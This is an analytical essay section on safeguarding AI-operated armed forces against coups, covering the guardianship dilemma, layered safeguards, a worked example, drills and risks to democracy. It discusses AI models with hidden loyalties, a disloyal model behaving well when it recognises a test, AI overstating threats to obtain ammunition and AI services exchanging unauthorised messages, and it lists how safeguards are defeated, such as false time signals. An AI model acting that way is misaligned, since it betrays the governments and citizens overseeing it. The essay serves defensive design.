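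States can also compensate for a weak army. Sudduth reviews evidence from 1970 to 2001 that leaders who coup-proof their forces turn to substitutes, such as alliances and weapons of mass destruction. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran while Saddam Hussein feared that a larger conventional army would endanger him. A government that slows down its AI-operated force might likewise rely more on allies or nuclear weapons. Allied machines stationed in the country would then need safeguards too.

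### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. The dilemma applies to skill as well as weapons. *Training the Man on Horseback*, published in War on the Rocks, argues that American training can improve foreign soldiers' ability to carry out a coup.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that this reasoning leaves something out. A successful coup does not make the country's enemies disappear, so the plotters still have to defeat them. In their model, the ruler's own guard has a strength of 1, the general's army has a strength of s, and the enemy has a strength of T. The army defeats the guard with probability s/(s + 1) and the enemy with probability s/(s + T). The general gets 1 if he ends up ruling, b if he stays loyal and the country survives,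 and 0 if he is defeated. Attempting a coup costs him c. He therefore attempts one when

(s/(s + 1) − b) × s/(s + T) > c

The table shows how strong an enemy has to be to keep the general loyal when b = 0.25 and c = 0.30, the values McMahon and Slantchev use to illustrate the model.

| Army's strength (guard = 1) | Chance that a coup defeats the guard | Weakest enemy that keeps the general loyal |
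|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 75% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 83% | 4.7 |
| 10 | 91% | 12.0 |

Coup-proofing can increase what a general loses by attempting a coup. If this loss, c, rises from 0.30 to 0.45, an army of strength 3 stays loyal against any enemy stronger than about 0.3, whereas before the enemy had to be stronger than 2. The ruler can then safely give the general a stronger army.

If the ruler knows how strong the enemy is, she can always keep the general loyal by limiting his resources, although this may leave the country poorly defended. If only the army knows, she risks either having a loyal army that cannot cope with a large threat, or preparing for a large threat and giving the general enough to overthrow her if the threat turns out to be small.

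Some evidence supports the model. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that the risk of a coup falls during prolonged wars between states. McMahon and Slantchev would expect this, because a long war shows both the ruler and the military how serious the threat is. But the risk may also fall because officers at the front have fewer chances to plot, which is closer to Talmadge and Piplani's own explanation. Mali is an awkward case for the model because its soldiers overthrew the government in 2012 during a rebellion that they then had to face themselves.

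In the model, however, the enemy's strength does not affect the army's choice if attempting a coup costs nothing (c = 0), because the army is equally likely to defeat the enemy whether it stays loyal or takes over. The threat of invasion would therefore not make an AI system that loses nothing from a failed coup more loyal, and it would give a system secretly loyal to the invader more reason to turn against its own side.

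AI could also make it harder for a government to judge the threats it faces. If the systems that run the army also analyse intelligence, they can overstate a threat to get more ammunition released. A government should get its threat assessments from people and systems that have no part in running the army.

In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine adds that an army can betray a ruler without staging a coup, by declining to defend him against an uprising or rebellion. He thinks dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to save the ruler. Machines lack that motive, but a safeguard can unintentionally leave the ruler undefended. If every unit halts when its orders conflict, a plotter can keep loyal units out of the fight by sending them conflicting orders.

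### Costs that carry over to machines

Some of the harm coup-proofing does to an army comes from human motives. ISSF's *Roundtable 12 11* discusses Jason Lyall's *Divided Armies*, which argues that societies that repress their minorities field weaker armies. Mistreated soldiers fight less willingly and desert more often, and commanders who distrust them organise their units accordingly. Machines have no ethnic grievances, so a government that vets AI models instead of screening soldiers by tribe avoids this problem.

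A ruler also need not give up competence to get loyalty. McMahon and Slantchev argue that even with human officers, a ruler does best to appoint the ablest general and limit his resources, because the ruler must pay for resources but not for ability. For an AI-operated force, this suggests using the best available model and restricting its ammunition. But McMahon and Slantchev assume that the ruler knows what the general wants, and a government may be unable to rule out a hidden loyalty in its model. In that case, the older, better-understood model may still be the safer choice near the capital.

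Duplicate services remain expensive. In the engineer Frederick Lanchester's simple model of combat, a force's strength grows with the square of the number of units that can fight together. If an enemy can fight two services of 5,000 machines one at a time, their combined strength is only half that of a single force of 10,000. To match the single force, each service would need about 7,070 machines, or 41% more in total. The two services can recover much of this loss by sharing targets and warnings, but this requires a communication link between them.

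Keeping drones unarmed could weaken an army even more. In the earlier example, an army with six hours' warning had armed only 35% of its drones when the invasion began. In Lanchester's model, that gives it only about 12% of its full strength. The army could instead keep 30,000 of its 50,000 drones armed at the border, using short-range models that could not reach the capital. It would then have 36% of its full strength even without any warning.

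Waiting for signatures should cost much less, since officials can approve border missions in advance.

### Pressure from rivals

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition between states to push governments to give AI more power. A country that relies on people for its defence may fall behind one that does not. The same pressure applies to safeguards such as a ten-minute delay. If two hostile neighbours both accept the delay, neither gains an advantage over the other, but if one secretly removes it, that country has ten minutes in which to strike first. Each therefore has reason to suspect the other.

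An agreement to keep the safeguards would help only if each side could check that the other was complying. Foreign inspectors can count the ammunition in a depot and see where units are stationed. They would find it much harder to confirm that a weapon's software still requires two signatures, because an army could change the software after the inspectors left.

Pressure to loosen safeguards will also come from inside the army. Commanders may ask for an emergency bypass, which plotters could also use in a coup. A government should therefore prefer safeguards that its commanders can tolerate in a war. It should also make any suspension of those safeguards expire automatically unless the legislature consents to renew it.

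### A worked example

Suppose a republic plans to automate most of its army. It has 50,000 drones and five depots, as in the earlier example, and a hostile neighbour 400 kilometres from the capital. Its president commands the armed forces, appoints the defence minister and has begun to ignore court rulings.

The designers first have to say which route to a coup they fear most. In this case it is an unlawful order from the president. They also worry about a hidden loyalty in a supplier's model and, somewhat less, about the AI having misaligned aims. If they had ranked the supplier first, they would have spent most of their money on audits, which would not protect against an unlawful order from the president.

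They then choose measures from all four techniques. Independent auditors examine the models with full access to their weights and training data. Two AI services use unrelated models, and a human guard protects the parliament. Any movement towards the capital needs signatures from two of three officials: the defence minister, an officer of the legislature and a judge. Depots hold most of the ammunition, no more than 100 armed drones may be within reach of the capital, and the codes that allow weapons to fire expire after six hours.

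These safeguards are weaker than they look, because the president needs to win over only one official. An obedient model passes the audit, and both AI services accept any order with two valid signatures. The president can count on the minister to sign. The minister also appoints the head of the depots, and the commander of the guard reports to the president. The second signature can come from either the judge or the legislature's officer. With the earlier figure of 5% for each official, the president's chance of getting it is almost 10%.

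The designers can improve on this without buying anything by letting the legislature appoint the head of the depots and putting the guard under the speaker of the parliament. If the head of the depots and the commander of the guard could each stop the coup alone, and each has a 5% chance of joining it, the president needs both of them as well as the extra signature. His chance then falls to about 0.024%, or 1 in 4,100.

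As with the signatures, most of this gain would disappear if the same cause could sway all the officials. If there is a 1% chance that party loyalty does so, the risk is back to at least 1%. The legislature should therefore require a large majority for these appointments, so that one party cannot fill every post.

The changes also affect lawful orders, 97% of which would get two signatures in time. If the head of the depots is reachable only 90% of the time, the share of lawful orders that also get ammunition released falls to about 87%. Giving him a deputy who can act alone raises that share to 96%, but it doubles the president's chance of success to about 0.05%, because the president now has two people to approach. Most designers would probably accept that trade-off.

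### Finding what the safeguards share

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar layered approach for AI companies that use their most advanced systems internally. It compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, with one covering the holes in another. It proposes that each layer address a particular threat and that two dedicated bodies oversee how a company uses its own systems. This advice also matters for military buyers, because a supplier's internal AI may help build the models it sells.

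Layered safeguards protect a government only if they do not all share a weakness. For each safeguard, designers should record who appoints the people who run it, who wrote its software, where it gets its information, power and time signal, and who repairs it. Any answer that applies to more than one safeguard is a possible common cause of failure.

In the example, the designers might find that the weapons use satellite navigation signals to tell the time. A plotter who broadcast a false time signal could keep both a signed order and a firing code valid past their expiry times. Giving each lock its own sealed clock would fix this. The designers might also find that the depot staff and the three officials use the same identity card system, whose administrator could impersonate all of them.

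The designers should repeat the exercise for a model with a hidden loyalty. Such a model does not need the president or the judge, but it has to get past the audit, the signature verifier, the people in the depots and whichever forces remain loyal. This list includes items that did not matter against the president, such as a simulator that both suppliers used for training. A safeguard that appears on only one list may still be worth having, but the designers should not count it as protection against both threats.

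### Drills

A safeguard that nobody has tried to break may not work. There appears to be no published procedure for testing an AI-operated force against a coup, so the drills below are inferences from the safeguards' expected failure modes.

In one drill, the organisers send a unit an order to move towards the capital with one signature missing, then try an expired order and one addressed to a different unit. None of the machines should move. The organisers then have a commander try to get them moving by any means short of damaging them, such as the maintenance menu, because engineers often leave ways around a lock for their own convenience.

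In another drill, the organisers revoke the firing codes during an exercise with dummy ammunition and measure how long each weapon stays able to fire. They jam some of the weapons first, as a plotter would. If 300 randomly chosen drones all pass, the organisers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the fleet would fail. In a fleet of 50,000, that could still mean up to 500 drones, five times as many as the designers allow near the capital. Lowering that limit to 100 would take about 1,500 tests without a failure.

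In the hardest drill, part of one AI service plays a disloyal force on a training ground, and the other service and the human guard have to block it using simulated fire. Partway through, the organisers cut the loyal side's link to headquarters to see whether its standing orders are enough without it. They also check whether the two AI services exchange unauthorised messages. At the end, they order both sides to stop and check that both do.

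These drills test locks and people better than they test a model's loyalty, because a disloyal model may recognise an exercise and behave perfectly. Designers can partly address this by installing a deliberately disloyal model in a few unarmed machines on a closed range and letting it try to get past the restraints. If the hardware stops it, the government depends less on knowing whether its own model is loyal. A more capable model might still find a way out that the test model missed.

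Drills also give plotters cover, as the supposed manoeuvres did in Morocco in 1971. Organisers should therefore tell the speaker, a judge and the guard's commander about each drill in advance, but not the units or officials being tested.

The table lists what a designer, or someone judging the design, should look for.

| Measure | What it stops | What defeats it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
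| Audit with full access | Hidden loyalties and misaligned aims that current methods can find | Open obedience to a ruler, or a loyalty that the methods miss | Auditors miss a loyalty planted to test them |
| Fingerprint of the weights | Altered or swapped models | A loyalty planted before anyone took the fingerprint | A code does not match, or inspectors cannot read the weights |
| Second AI service | One supplier's disloyal model | A shared flaw or a shared commander | Both services make the same unusual mistake |
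| Human guard | A disloyal machine force, if the guard can fight it | Superior weapons, or a commander who joins the plot | The guard keeps losing exercises against machines |
| Two of three signatures | One official's unlawful order | Allies in two of the posts, or machines that ignore the rule | Officials sign within seconds or approve fake orders |
| Separate signature verifier | Movement without approval | Stolen keys or rewired hardware | A machine moves during a drill without valid codes |
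| Separate custody of depots | Rapid arming | Hoarded ammunition, or one person who controls every depot | Stocks do not match the records |
| Expiring firing codes | Continued fire after a force has turned | A false time signal or a stolen code | A weapon can fire after its code expires |
| Outside record of movements | Secret preparations | Falsified reports or too many alarms | Units stop reporting, or nobody reads the alarms |

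One sign of failure should be enough to start an investigation, but it rarely proves a plot. A missing crate of ammunition may be a clerical error. The government should decide in advance which signs are serious enough to ground a unit, or officials will argue about it during the crisis.

### A force that cannot turn and a ruler who does

Most rulers who developed these techniques wanted to stay in power, often against their people's wishes. An AI-operated force that never turns on its government could make such a ruler almost impossible to remove.

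Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which human security forces make a government depend on its people, both of which AI could weaken. First, a government cannot badly mistreat its soldiers and police, or the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Second, soldiers and police can refuse particular orders, as individuals or as organisations. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. AI could also help a state predict and suppress protests before they put any pressure on it.

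Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems appeal to governments partly because, if successfully controlled, they do not build their own power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. Rulers can therefore remove this check on their power while claiming only to make the army more reliable.

Coup-proofing also changes how rulers use force abroad. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, studied leaders who start foreign conflicts to protect themselves at home. According to Sudduth, coup-proofed autocrats have less reason to start such conflicts because they are less afraid of a coup and their armies are weaker. A loyal AI-operated force would give a ruler the same security without necessarily weakening his army, so it could remove one of the restraints on him. Sudduth also reports research suggesting that defeat in war does little harm to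 coup-proofed leaders at home, because their officers cannot punish them for it.

But soldiers' discretion is an unreliable safeguard. Most of the leaders in Zhu's data who tried to outstay their mandate succeeded, so those carrying out their orders often did not stop them. The Belfer Center's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* describes how Tunisia's army obeyed President Kais Saied's order to shut down the parliament. Saied had promoted senior officers and appointed a military doctor as health minister. The army's habit of staying out of politics may also have helped him. One general said that refusing "would have been intervention into the political arena". An AI system trained to be strictly apolitical might obey for a similar reason.

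These cases leave out every leader who stayed within the law because he feared his soldiers would refuse, so they do not show that soldiers' discretion is useless. A government that automates its army removes that fear for every future leader, including those who would never have risked giving an unlawful order.

Supporters of shared control reply that the same techniques can protect a constitution instead of a ruler. Early American politicians wanted a weak army for roughly that reason. Powell quotes Elbridge Gerry, later vice president, calling standing armies in peacetime "dangerous to the liberties of a free people". Forethought's joint approvals and Shulman's audits by rival parties apply the same idea to AI. If the legislature and the courts hold some of the keys, the president cannot use the force against them without their help. In the worked example, moving two posts out of the president's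 control did more to prevent a self-coup than buying a second AI service.

Shared control works less well against a slow takeover. A party that wins several elections can lawfully fill the court, the legislature's offices and the depots with its own people, until one group holds all the keys. Staggered terms and large majorities for appointments would delay this but cannot prevent it if the party keeps winning. Brooks, in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, warns that focusing narrowly on control of the military can obscure threats from newer means of coercion. Under rules that cover only the army, a president who cannot send drones to the parliament may still be able to use AI surveillance to blackmail its members.

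Kulveit and colleagues' objection also applies when institutions balance one another. A legislature and a court that share control of an AI-operated army can restrain the president, but they no longer need citizens to serve as soldiers. If AI also produces most of the tax revenue, they need citizens even less, and elections may matter less in practice. Keeping people in a few essential posts, such as the parliament's guard and the depots, preserves some dependence on citizens. So does a rule that the army's authority to hold ammunition lapses unless a newly elected legislature renews it. The United States Constitution similarly bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time.

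When a government asks foreign suppliers or allies to help secure its AI-operated force, they can check whether the head of government, acting only with people he can dismiss, could use the force against the legislature. If he could, better locks and audits would mainly protect him.
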